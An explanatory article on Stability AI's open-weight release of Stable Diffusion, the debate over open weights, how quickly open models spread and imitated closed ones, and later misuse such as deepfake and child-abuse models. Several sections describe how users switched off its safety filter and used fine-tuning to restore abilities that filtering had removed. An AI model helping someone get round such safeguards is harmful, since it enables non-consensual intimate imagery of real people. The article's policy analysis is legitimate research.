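# Stability AI and the debate over open-weight AI

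## The 2022 release and the two readings of it

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded the London company Stability AI in 2020. On 22 August 2022 the company publicly released Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that turns a written prompt, such as "photograph of an astronaut riding a pink horse", into a picture. Its makers trained it on captioned images from the web to link words with visual features, such as the look of a dog's fur. To make a picture, the program starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, using the prompt to guide each one.

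Training a model produces a file of learned numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenAI did not release the weights of its rival image generator, DALL-E 2. People sent prompts to OpenAI's servers and got pictures back, an arrangement known as a closed model. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model because Stability AI let anyone download its weights. The developer Simon Willison pointed to this difference in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), writing that "they released the whole thing". The program needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, so a good home computer could run it.

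The developer of a closed model can filter prompts, keep logs, ban users and withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why these controls fail once the weights are public. Users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model. They can also train the model further on a small set of examples (fine-tuning) to add a style, a person's face or an ability that the developer tried to keep out. The developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded. The same openness lets outside researchers study a model directly and spreads power over the technology more widely.

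The method behind Stable Diffusion came from outside Stability AI. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Patrick Esser of Runway, another AI company, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich with leading the work, which built on their own academic research. Stability supplied computing power and some staff, and two open research groups, EleutherAI and LAION, also helped.

The weights came with a licence and a filter. The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allows commercial use, forbids unlawful or exploitative use, and requires anyone who redistributes the model to include the terms. Many writers, including Clark (2022) in *Import AI 301*, called the model open source, though open-source licences normally do not restrict what the software is used for. The filter, which Stability called a safety classifier, blocked sexual images, but users who ran the model themselves could remove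 it.

OpenAI had been far more guarded with DALL-E 2 in April 2022. It removed offensive images from the training data, tested the model, and had an independent team look for problems. It withheld the architecture and weights. Applicants gave an email address and a reason for wanting access, then waited. OpenAI filtered prompts and images, suspended users who kept trying forbidden requests, and updated the system as problems appeared.

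### The safety reading

That list of precautions comes from *The Slippery Slope from DALLE-2 to Deepfake Anarchy* (2022), a case study by the MIT researchers Casper, Christoffersen and Yew. They wrote it for the Alignment Forum, a site for research on keeping advanced AI safe. Critics of open weights often cite the study, but it blames OpenAI as well as Stability.

The authors accepted that OpenAI's precautions had worked on its own product. They knew of no clear case in which anyone had made DALL-E 2 produce particularly offensive pictures. Later researchers did get some sexual content out of it, though apparently nobody used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. The authors thought OpenAI's mistake was to publish many details of its approach and show that such a model could be built, which made it easier for others to fund and develop imitations. OpenAI's report on the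 risks barely mentioned imitators, although BLOOM had already followed OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Stability then produced a comparable model, confirmed that DALL-E 2 had been a principal inspiration, and released it within five months.

Stability had meant to screen the first users through a sign-up form on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Someone leaked the weights a few days before the release date, and in September Hugging Face opened access to everyone. The paper's general rule was that "the weakest access link determines how accessible a given AI technology system is". Even if OpenAI restricted its own generator, people who wanted an unrestricted one could use Stability's.

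They were most concerned about non-consensual intimate imagery, sexual pictures of real people made or shared without their consent. They argued that making such pictures before 2022 took plenty of source material, time or skill, whereas DreamBooth, a fine-tuning technique, could teach an image model a person's likeness from three to five photographs. They compared Photoshop to a musket and Stable Diffusion to an assault rifle.

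They set three conditions for a responsible release. A developer should narrow what the system can do, limit access effectively, and publish a full account of costs and benefits. They thought both image generators failed the third condition because they saw no fundamental social benefit beyond entertainment. They also urged researchers to cut back work on risky capabilities, and regulators to focus on the few companies able to develop them first. Their larger worry was about a company that races to build very powerful AI first so that it can manage the technology responsibly, because its lead and caution would protect nobody if others could copy the result within months.

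That last step is an argument by analogy, and image generators may be a poor guide to other AI systems. Stable Diffusion was small enough to run at home, whereas a system that needs a data centre is harder to copy and to misuse in private. Still, rapid imitation is not limited to image generators. Casper and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, cite estimates that the best open-weight models are only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones.

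Readers objected most to the verdict on harms and benefits. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew had posted a longer version on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. One commenter there asked whether the same reasoning would have condemned film in the 1910s, given its value for propaganda. Another observed that society does not restrict cameras to prevent voyeurism. The authors answered that film had obvious uses in education and communication, and asked what image generators could offer to match. The second commenter suggested pictures in place of text-heavy slides and scientific papers. On the Alignment Forum, a reader defended free tools for artists who cannot afford commercial ones and preferred law enforcement to "strangling the technology in the crib".

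A more damaging objection was that the case study contained no estimate of how many people the models had harmed. The authors replied by citing a study that found about 15,000 deepfakes online in 2019. That figure is evidence of an existing problem, but it predates both models and so does not measure how much either added. Another reader, who had used Stable Diffusion for a week, reported that convincing fakes took a long time to make and were probably easier to make in Photoshop. The authors responded largely with a forecast that later evidence could test, pointing to DreamBooth, simpler interfaces and better models on the way.

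Other commenters said that someone else would have built the model anyway, and that governments should regulate uses of the technology but leave the technology itself free, as they do with gene editing. The authors thought delay was worthwhile even if the technology was inevitable. They also said they did not want government bans and did not think every version of such models was harmful, a milder position than their call to curtail advanced capabilities research.

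Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat in the House of Representatives, had already written to the National Security Advisor and the director of the White House science office in September 2022, asking them to act on an "unsafe release". She argued that Stability "knew or should have known" how people would use the model. As evidence she quoted Mostaque's advice to users who wanted to make offensive images: "make it on your own GPUs [graphics processors] when the model is released". She also cited reports of generated pictures of beaten Asian women, and of pornography on the message board 4chan, some of it depicting real people. The non-profit Vote Smart holds the full text of her letter.

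Eshoo compared such models to nuclear materials, which have both civilian and destructive uses, and asked officials to consider export controls. She also praised Stability's aim of widening access to AI and promoted publicly funded computing for researchers as a safer way to do it. She called the extent of illegal use "unknowable", because people generated the pictures on their own machines, and thought it "plausible and probable" that some depicted children. She therefore had stronger evidence of foresight than of harm. Export controls could restrict the next release, but they could not recover the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

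### The open reading

Mostaque's main defence was that control of these models should not rest with "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto", as he put it in an August 2022 interview with the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, whose column the Taipei Times carried. He worried more about a few companies controlling access to AI than about misuse of his own model, and he expected 99 percent of users to have good intentions. He said of fake pictures that "the instability and chaos was coming anyway" and that people would learn to trust images less.

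The complaint about self-appointed gatekeepers and the claim that chaos was coming anyway are separate arguments. The first concerns legitimate authority, so it could be right even if openness did considerable harm. The second is a factual claim about what other developers would have done. Olson agreed that monopolistic companies should not be the sole gatekeepers, but she objected to Mostaque's talk of "democratizing" AI, since democracy depends on governance and the released model had almost none. Mostaque could point only to a debate among several thousand developers and supporters on Discord, a chat service, about when release would be safe. That group was larger than a company's safety team but was also unelected.

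Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and teacher, defended the release on the grounds that it was useful. In *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI*, a letter to his readers a few weeks later, he argued that Stability's manner of release came closer to "open AI" than OpenAI's did. He was excited that other developers were already building the model into drawing tools. He expected image generators to do for art what cheap smartphone cameras had done for photography, and he hoped that generated images would make it cheaper to train other systems, such as those for self-driving cars. The letter explains why programmers welcomed the release so warmly, but it doesn't discuss misuse, so it offers no answer to critics who accept all the benefits but think the harms are larger.

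Ryan Khurana, chief of staff at the generative AI company WOMBO.ai, answered Eshoo in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). He wanted the law to punish people who commit crimes with a general-purpose tool and leave the tool alone, as it does with Photoshop and the internet. He noted that Stability also ran a paid service with content restrictions, and that outsiders had used the public code to rebuild many features of DALL-E 2 at much lower cost. His rule works best when the police can identify the offender, but Eshoo's complaint was that private use of a downloaded model leaves no record with the developer.

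Stability gave its fullest defence on 13 May 2023, in written comments to the US Senate's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Stability AI (2023) rested the case for openness on transparency, competition and resilience:

- Researchers and authorities can inspect an open model, test it and develop safeguards, whereas outsiders must largely trust the developer of a closed one.
- Small companies can build products without the expense of training a model from the beginning, so fewer markets depend on a handful of suppliers.
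- A bank or public agency can adapt a model on its own machines, keep confidential data at home, and avoid dependence on an outside provider for critical infrastructure.

Stability AI compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The comparison works better for competition and independence than for transparency. A programmer can read Linux's source code and see what each part does, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and Stability itself told the senators that recent models' outputs can be hard to explain or reproduce.

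Stability said that it filtered the pictures people made through its hosted services and could attach metadata showing their origin. Those safeguards depend on the control that a closed provider has, so they don't affect a copy of the model on somebody's own computer. Removing unsafe images before training does affect downloaded copies, because the model learns less about what was removed. Stability said it did this for versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI", which does not cover the original Stable Diffusion because that was a joint project.

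Mostaque also told the senators that he had signed an open letter that few other heads of AI companies supported, and described it as a call for "greater caution" with powerful models. The letter, which the Future of Life Institute organised in March 2023, called more specifically for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, Semafor reported. Mostaque said at the time that he did not agree with everything in it, but that the speed of the race was unsafe for a technology its creators considered a possible existential risk.

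His signature is consistent with his defence of openness, because the request concerned the power of new systems, not existing image generators. It would also have restricted Stability little, since the company's first language models had three and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), against 175 billion for GPT-3. Stability told the Senate that "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards", and suggested that authorities consider information-security guidelines for their developers. If those guidelines required developers to protect the weights from theft, the developers could hardly publish the weights. On that interpretation, Stability and its critics disagreed about which models' weights should be withheld, and whether Stable Diffusion was one of those models.

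### What later writers made of it

In *Acceleration AI Ethics* (2023), James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University, built a theory on the contrast between OpenAI and Stability. He took OpenAI to represent an ethics in which developers must justify each step before they take it, and Stability to represent "acceleration ethics", in which innovation has value in itself and the burden of justification falls on whoever wants to stop it. On this second view, the proper response to harm from AI is more AI. His example was a $200,000 prize for an open-source deepfake detector, which let people look for a remedy while Stable Diffusion remained in use. Brusseau granted that a prize might produce nothing useful but regarded that as an empirical matter outside his ethical argument, though it is hard to set aside when judging the release by its results.

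By 2025 the safety argument had become narrower. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) treat Stable Diffusion as a warning that developers of video generators should have heeded. They write that Stability's safeguards were "no substantial barrier to misuse" because nobody could enforce the licence, the company reported no testing for intimate imagery, and users could disable the filter. They conclude that developers contribute foreseeably to harm they could have reduced if they repeat the pattern of publicly releasing the weights of a capable model that has learned from sexual material and has too little protection built in.

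Casper and Yew worked on both this paper and the 2022 case study, but their emphasis changed. In 2022 they named originators such as OpenAI as the main bottleneck. In the later paper they place responsibility chiefly on developers who publish weights without effective safeguards, and on model hubs, the sites that distribute models and their modified versions. Their revised argument still allows for open releases with cleaner training data and stronger protections. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that had supported the original release, co-wrote the later paper. In their 2026 paper, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues also use the episode as a precedent without naming Stability, citing child sexual abuse material made with modified open image models as a reason to develop safeguards that survive tampering.

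Stability continued to cite its record as proof that openness spreads opportunity. In a later policy submission, the company reported more than 150 million downloads of its models and over 300,000 contributing developers and creators, and said that Stable Diffusion underpinned up to 80 percent of AI-generated imagery. These figures measure reach, which someone who believes that most uses are harmless will count in the company's favour. But a large share of all generated images is also consistent with the view that the company's early decisions about safeguards mattered a great deal.

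Eshoo's position also shifted, though not completely. In August 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both members of Congress, wrote to the speaker of California's State Assembly to oppose SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. They called openness "critical to the transparency and safety of these systems" and feared that the bill would push developers towards closed models. They wanted lawmakers to deal with demonstrable abuses, including non-consensual pornography, before speculative ones. Eshoo still regarded the harm she had raised in 2022 as real, but she had become much warier of restricting open release to address it. The letter does not mention Stable Diffusion.

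Evidence cannot settle whether a few companies should decide what everyone else may generate, but it can test three claims on which the rest of the dispute depends. The first is that Stability's decision brought the capability to the public sooner, as critics say, though Mostaque said the upheaval was coming regardless. The second is that open weights added to the harm from abusive pictures and that the company could have prevented some of it. The critics' case needs both points, however many such pictures were made. The third is that releasing open models could be financially sustainable. Mostaque told Olson that Stability would earn its income from special access and from licences to generate famous characters, and the promise of lasting competition depended on some company being able to pay for training models that it then gave away.

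## How fast the capability spread, and whether it would have spread anyway

OpenAI published its DALL-E 2 paper on 13 April 2022, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public 131 days later. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*, an essay for software engineers from that autumn, dates many of the steps before and after the release:

- December 2021: The researchers behind Stable Diffusion publish their method, latent diffusion, along with its code.
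- April 2022: OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 and admits a limited number of users.
- May: Google describes a rival generator, Imagen, but keeps it private. Outsiders write their own version of the code within three days, without Google's trained weights.
- July: OpenAI and a smaller company, Midjourney, open their generators to wider testing on their own services.
- Second week of August: Stability gives its model to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022).
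- 17 August: Someone leaks the weights on 4chan, by the dating in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. Another account puts the leak on 19 August.
- 22 August: Stability releases the model to everyone.
- September: Volunteers adapt the fine-tuning technique DreamBooth to Stable Diffusion. OpenAI drops its waiting list.
- 20 October: Runway publishes version 1.5.
- November: Stability releases version 2.0, and Civitai, a site for sharing modified image models, opens.

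The leak gave people the model only a few days early. But it shows that the sign-up form was a weak control, because Stability had already given the complete model to about a thousand people, any of whom could pass it on.

### Why it moved so quickly

Stable Diffusion was small because latent diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture. The model removes noise from this version, and a separate component then expands the result into pixels. A picture 512 pixels square becomes a 64-by-64 grid, which takes 48 times fewer numbers to describe. The model had about one billion parameters, and Willison put the file at around 4.2 gigabytes, about the size of a film on DVD.

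Stability AI recommended Nvidia graphics cards at launch and promised versions for other hardware later, but users began adapting the model without waiting. To reduce the memory it needed, they stored its numbers less precisely and loaded parts of it in turn. One modified version ran in 2.4 gigabytes of graphics memory, about a third of the official figure. Six days after the release, Willison pointed to instructions for running the model on a Mac, a web interface that replaced typed commands, and a demonstration of a Photoshop plugin. People were also using the model to turn rough sketches into finished pictures, which gave them more control over composition than a written prompt did.

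DreamBooth is the clearest case of users building on each other's work. Researchers at Google and Boston University invented it, and Google had demonstrated it on Imagen, which outsiders could not use. Volunteers had a version working on Stable Diffusion in 12 days, according to Latent Space, and cut its hardware requirements by 79 percent over the next 25 days. By 8 October it needed only 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. The three programmers who did most of this work had no connection with the original team.

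A method called LoRA then made sharing easier. DreamBooth produced a new copy of the whole model for each subject, whereas LoRA stores only the changes, in a small add-on file that other users can load alongside the original weights. Everyone started from the same weights, so one person's add-on or memory-saving technique usually worked for others. Users of DALL-E 2 could share prompts but not improvements to the model.

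The main figures for how far the model spread come from Stability itself, and they count different things. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Stability AI raises $101M in new funding* (2022) reported the company's claim that more than 200,000 developers had downloaded the model within eight weeks of its release. In November 2023 Stability's head of public policy, Brooks, gave a figure of over 100 million downloads in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, but this covered all the company's models, including those for language and audio. A press release from Stability AI (2026) put downloads of the Stable Diffusion models alone at more than 350 million by August 2026. One person or automated system can download the same file many times, so the number of users is probably far lower. But download counts also leave out copies people passed to each other and people who used the model through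 somebody else's website.

### The dispute over version 1.5

Stability did not control the model either. On 20 October 2022 Runway, whose researcher Patrick Esser had co-led the original work, uploaded version 1.5 to Hugging Face. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, the Hugging Face employee julien-c reported that Stability had asked for version 1.5 to be removed, "characterizing it as a leak of their IP". Hugging Face marked the ownership as disputed and invited both companies to explain themselves in the thread.

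Runway's chief executive replied there that version 1.5 continued research by Esser and Robin Rombach, that it had the same open licence as before, and that Runway had not breached anyone's rights. The reply portrayed Stability as only a donor, thanking it "for the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability's lawyers withdrew the request, so no court decided who owned the weights.

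Commenters in the thread, discussing an article on Stability's position, concluded that the company had held back version 1.5 to make sexual deepfakes harder to produce, after Anna Eshoo complained to the White House. If they were right, Stability was attempting some of the caution its critics had demanded, and a partner overrode it. Some commenters welcomed the partner's action. One argued that people who already had an uncensored version would refuse to upgrade to a censored one.

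Runway later took down its page for version 1.5, but another user then uploaded an archival copy, which is now Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page. Like Stability, Runway could not withdraw the model. The episode also makes Stability's decision in August harder to judge, because refusing to publish would have delayed the model only if Runway and the Munich researchers had agreed to wait too.

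### Would someone else have done it?

Most of what a competitor needed was already public. The method and code had been online since December 2021, and the training pictures came from LAION's open collection. The final training run cost about $600,000. Mostaque said that experiments had used some 13 times as much computing, which would have cost roughly $8 million at the same price, but many companies could have afforded both. Weaker open generators also existed. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion Gets Public Release* compared the launch to that of Craiyon, formerly DALL-E mini, which many internet users had taken up.

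The weakness in this argument is that the closest rivals, Google and Midjourney, could build good image generators but did not release their weights. Their progress is therefore weak evidence of when the next open model would have come. OpenAI's language models show how much that wait can vary. Two master's students reproduced GPT-2 within about six months of its announcement. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, but BLOOM, an open model of similar size, was not released until July 2022. The longer wait suggests that when a model is expensive to copy, published methods are not enough, and somebody must also be willing to pay for the training and then give the result away.

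Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, conceded that generators of offensive content were "probably always inevitable", but objected that they were "not this soon", because delay gives regulators and safety researchers a better chance of keeping up. They called for less work on risky capabilities, except where progress is inevitable within a certain period and the only choice is between a more dangerous model and a less dangerous one. A defender of Stability could try to use that exception, but would have to show that Stable Diffusion was the less dangerous choice.

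The value of a delay depends on what people would have done with the extra time. A few months would probably have changed little in American federal law, because Congress did not make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without consent until May 2025. The critics have a stronger case on training data. Stability filtered explicit images out of the data for version 2.0, which it released three months after the original. If all the partners had waited until November, the first widely used open model might have been trained on filtered data.

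Evidence could in principle show whether Stability's release caused the capability to spread or only made it spread sooner. If it only sped up the spread, its effect should shrink as other developers release open models. A lasting effect would suggest that Stability played a larger role. Training records from other laboratories would help most, if they showed that an open release was already planned before August 2022. Comparisons with voice and video generators, whose open versions arrived on different schedules, could show whether abuse rises when weights become public or when the technology improves.

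In December 2022 the South Korean company Kakao Brain published the weights of Karlo, an image generator based on the method in OpenAI's DALL-E 2 paper. This supports the idea that Stability mainly changed when the capability spread, although Kakao Brain used the same licence as Stable Diffusion and may have been following Stability's example. Still, it seems more likely that Stability sped up the spread by some months, perhaps a year, than that the technology would have stayed closed without it. Stability probably had a more lasting influence on which model people built on, because the tools and add-ons made for Stable Diffusion gave users a reason to stay with it.

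### How far the case carries over to language models

In March 2023 Willison wrote that large language models were "having their Stable Diffusion moment". Meta had offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and someone leaked the weights about a week later. A programmer then released software that ran a compressed version on a laptop, and Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest model to follow instructions. The result, Alpaca, took about three hours and $600 to make. Stable Diffusion had followed much the same sequence in 2022, from restricted access to a leak, smaller hardware and cheap adaptation.

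Two months later the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher titled *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. A moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. The memo drew the same comparison with Stable Diffusion, credited LoRA with letting outsiders take part cheaply, and warned that people would not pay for a restricted model if free ones were about as good.

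The memo's author correctly predicted that open developers would keep following closely, but also expected small models that people could improve quickly to win out over giant ones. The strongest open models have instead become enormous. According to Tunguz, an investor, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion. Kimi K3 therefore has nearly 3,000 times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes, some 200 times the graphics memory that Stable Diffusion needed at launch. Few individuals own hardware that could run it at a useful speed.

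People can still rent the hardware or pay a company to run the model for them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A hosting company can keep logs and refuse customers, which restores some of the control lost through open release, but only if the company chooses to use it. Individuals can also still run smaller models themselves. A November 2026 post on Willison's blog is about running a Qwen 3.8 model with 27 billion parameters on a laptop.

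The newest estimate of the gap between open and closed language models is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), published on 3 December. Raschka measured how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had achieved earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In June, the AI company Doubleword had extended a trend line on a single benchmark and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). Doubleword cautioned in the post that one benchmark could not give the whole picture.

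Other measurements put the gap somewhat wider, and it depends on the task:

- Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on how long a task each kind of model can complete.
- On cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in October, while the UK's AI Security Institute had put it at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
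- US government evaluators placed one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind, as FutureSearch reports.

These numbers can overstate or understate closed models' lead. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky result. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at such luck and can make their lead look longer than it is. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models handle unfamiliar work better than open models with similar scores, so the scores may understate their lead in usefulness. Cloutier and colleagues nevertheless judge Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success.

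Raschka's figure of 93 days, which is based on benchmark scores rather than release dates, is shorter than the 131 days between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Imitation has therefore been fast for language models too, even though the strongest are too large to run on a home computer.

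## Misuse of the released models, and how much could have been prevented

Private use of Stable Diffusion leaves no record, so nobody knows how many abusive pictures people have made with it. Researchers have instead counted the modified versions of the model that people share on model hubs. These counts show what users wanted the model to do, but not how many pictures they made or how many people they hurt.

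### What people built on the released models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the largest count of models that imitate real people. It reports that Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by their uploaders at the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Not everyone depicted was famous. More than 1,000 of the models also carried an Instagram tag, and one of these depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. One user uploaded 975 of the models.

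A model of a celebrity can have innocent uses. Uploaders tagged about 15 percent of these models "sexy" and fewer than 1 percent "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). The tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai did not allow sexual pictures of real people on its site, which gave uploaders a reason not to mention it.

The tag search did not show which company's model each uploader had started from, so Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face whose names mentioned either Stable Diffusion or Flux, a competing open-weight generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. About 2,080 imitated identifiable people, and 96 percent of those depicted women. Uploaders had built 810 on Stable Diffusion and 1,271 on Flux, even though Flux had been out for less than five months, so people who wanted to make such models no longer depended on Stability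 by the end of 2024.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covered eight hubs and a wider range of misuse. The researchers searched with 99 keywords, sorted the results with a language model, and identified 23,947 models built for services that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. Three quarters offered sexual content and 38 percent offered copyrighted characters, with some overlap, so the total includes a lot of lawful adult material and fan art. It also counts each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, separately. The most serious categories were smaller, with 935 models that imitated real people and 1,105 that placed minors in sexual contexts.

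Most of the models in this collection derive from Stable Diffusion. Developers built 4,812 of them on versions 1.x or 2.x and 1,341 on SDXL, the successor that Stability released in July 2023. Another 12,905 are built on Illustrious, Pony and NoobAI, three model families that other developers derived from SDXL. Together these make up about 80 percent of the total. However, Stability has claimed that its models account for up to 80 percent of all AI-generated imagery, so their share of this collection may reflect how popular they were for all purposes, lawful or not.

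### Abuse material in the training data

In December 2023 researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the collection of captioned web pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they mainly compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with databases of known material, so they did not have to view the material itself. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances and said outside organisations had validated 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

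The suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million of the collection's entries, and it is hard to tell how much they affected the model. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) explained in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that researchers previously thought image generators produced abuse material by combining what they learned from adult pornography with what they learned from ordinary photographs of children. The Stanford group thought the illegal images probably made harmful output easier to produce. But even if a developer had removed every illegal image, a model could still combine what it learned from the two lawful kinds.

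The stronger criticism of Stability and its partners is that they could have audited the training data before releasing Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Google also trained its Imagen generator on a LAION collection. O'Brien and Hadero report that Google decided in 2022 not to make that model public because an audit of the data found pornography and racist slurs.

Stability responded to the Stanford findings by saying that it hosted only filtered versions and had not released the older version that the Stanford report named as the most popular model for explicit imagery. The description fits version 1.5, which Runway had published over Stability's objection. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said "We can't take that back" about the older model.

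Child-protection organisations publish larger and more recent totals, but these cover every AI system. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that tracks abuse material online, identified 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, though some concerned material other than images, such as grooming guides. Both series show a growing problem, but not how much of it came from Stability's models, so they cannot settle what the 2022 release caused.

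### What happened when Stability filtered the data

Stability removed sexual pictures from version 2's training data, which gave Kamachee and colleagues a natural experiment. They counted the models on Civitai built on three generations of Stable Diffusion, and compared the number tagged as sexual with the number not tagged that way. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Generation | Models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per non-sexual model | Sexual share of all models | Approximate total |
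|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (from August 2022) | 37,075 | 0.49 | 33% | 113,000 |
| 2.x (from November 2022) | 186 | 0.20 | 17% | 1,100 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | 19,015 | 0.69 | 41% | 47,000 |

A ratio of 0.49 means 49 sexual models for every 100 others, or 33 percent of the total (49 out of 149). The same calculation gives 17 percent for version 2 and 41 percent for SDXL.

The number of sexual models fell about 200-fold between versions 1 and 2, but this overstates the effect of filtering. Hardly anyone built on version 2 for any purpose, so the total number of models fell about 100-fold, and the sexual share only halved. If version 2's users had made sexual models at the earlier rate, Civitai would have had about 370 sexual models based on version 2 instead of 186.

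Filtering may also have caused some of the 100-fold fall. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". Another user complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists, which a filter for sexual pictures would not obviously explain. The cause may have been version 2's new text encoder, the component that interprets prompts. Kamachee and colleagues accept that design changes and users' preferences could explain part of the difference.

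People who rejected version 2 could keep using version 1.5, so the low count for version 2 mostly reflects misuse continuing on the earlier version rather than harm the filter prevented. Filtering the first release would probably have prevented more harm, since users would have had no unfiltered open model of similar quality to use instead.

SDXL makes the comparison harder to interpret. Kamachee and colleagues infer from its high sexual share that Stability gave in to the backlash and resumed training on sexual pictures. Stability's technical report gives no details either way. But five months after SDXL came out, Stability responded to the Stanford findings by saying that its filters removed unsafe content before it reached the model. The filters may have been loose. If they were strict, users must have put back what Stability took out, and filtering looks much less useful than the figures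 for version 2 suggest.

Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate content from all the training data for its Wan video generators, yet Wan had the largest share of sexual models and videos of any open video generator that Kamachee and colleagues studied on Civitai. They could not tell whether the filter was weak or users had overcome it, because Alibaba had published only one sentence about the filtering and did not answer their questions.

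Stability's 2023 technical report on its video generator, Stable Video Diffusion, does not mention filtering out sexual material, although the model's licence prohibits non-consensual intimate imagery. The model accounted for 46 percent of search results in three sexual forums on Reddit, compared with 24 percent in three general ones. However, people had not adapted it for sexual content disproportionately often on Civitai or in an archive of Civitai's models.

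### The limits of filtering

Another precaution, recommended by child-safety groups, is to remove pictures of children from training data that includes adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. For legal and ethical reasons, they measured its effect with a harmless stand-in for abuse material. The best automatic detector missed about 6 percent of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a collection the size of LAION's. Filtering also damaged innocent uses; one filtered model, for example, became worse at drawing playgrounds.

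They concluded that the method gave limited protection to closed models and "no protection to open-weight models", because users could restore the missing ability by fine-tuning. This held even when they simulated a perfect filter.

Creţu and colleagues did not test removing sexual pictures, so doing that might still help. But their result makes it unlikely that any filter would stop a determined person with some skill. Kamachee and colleagues agree that fine-tuning can teach a filtered model to produce sexual content, but they defend filtering because they expect the extra work to put off many casual users. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Creţu and colleagues asked whether a capable attacker could succeed, while Kamachee and colleagues are concerned with how many people will try.

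Filters that run alongside a model give even less protection. Of the 1,141 complete models that Wang and colleagues collected, only 45 included the standard safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off.

### What open release added

Some of this abuse would have happened without any open model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what closed models and older tools already make possible. Their test has six steps:

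1. Describe the threat and who might carry it out.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation and biological weapons, and judged six of the seven incomplete as evidence of marginal risk. But its own analysis of altered intimate imagery found that open models posed "considerable marginal risk". People had made such pictures with Photoshop for years, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models added to the risk because users could get round any restriction, adapt a model to a particular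 person and share the result with people who had no technical skill.

The finding is persuasive partly because the paper is broadly favourable to openness and its authors include staff of Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla.

It applies to open image models as a group, though. If Stability only made the technology available some months or a year sooner, it is responsible for the additional abuse in that period. It also has some responsibility for later abuse that its choice of training data made easier, because people kept building on version 1.x long afterwards.

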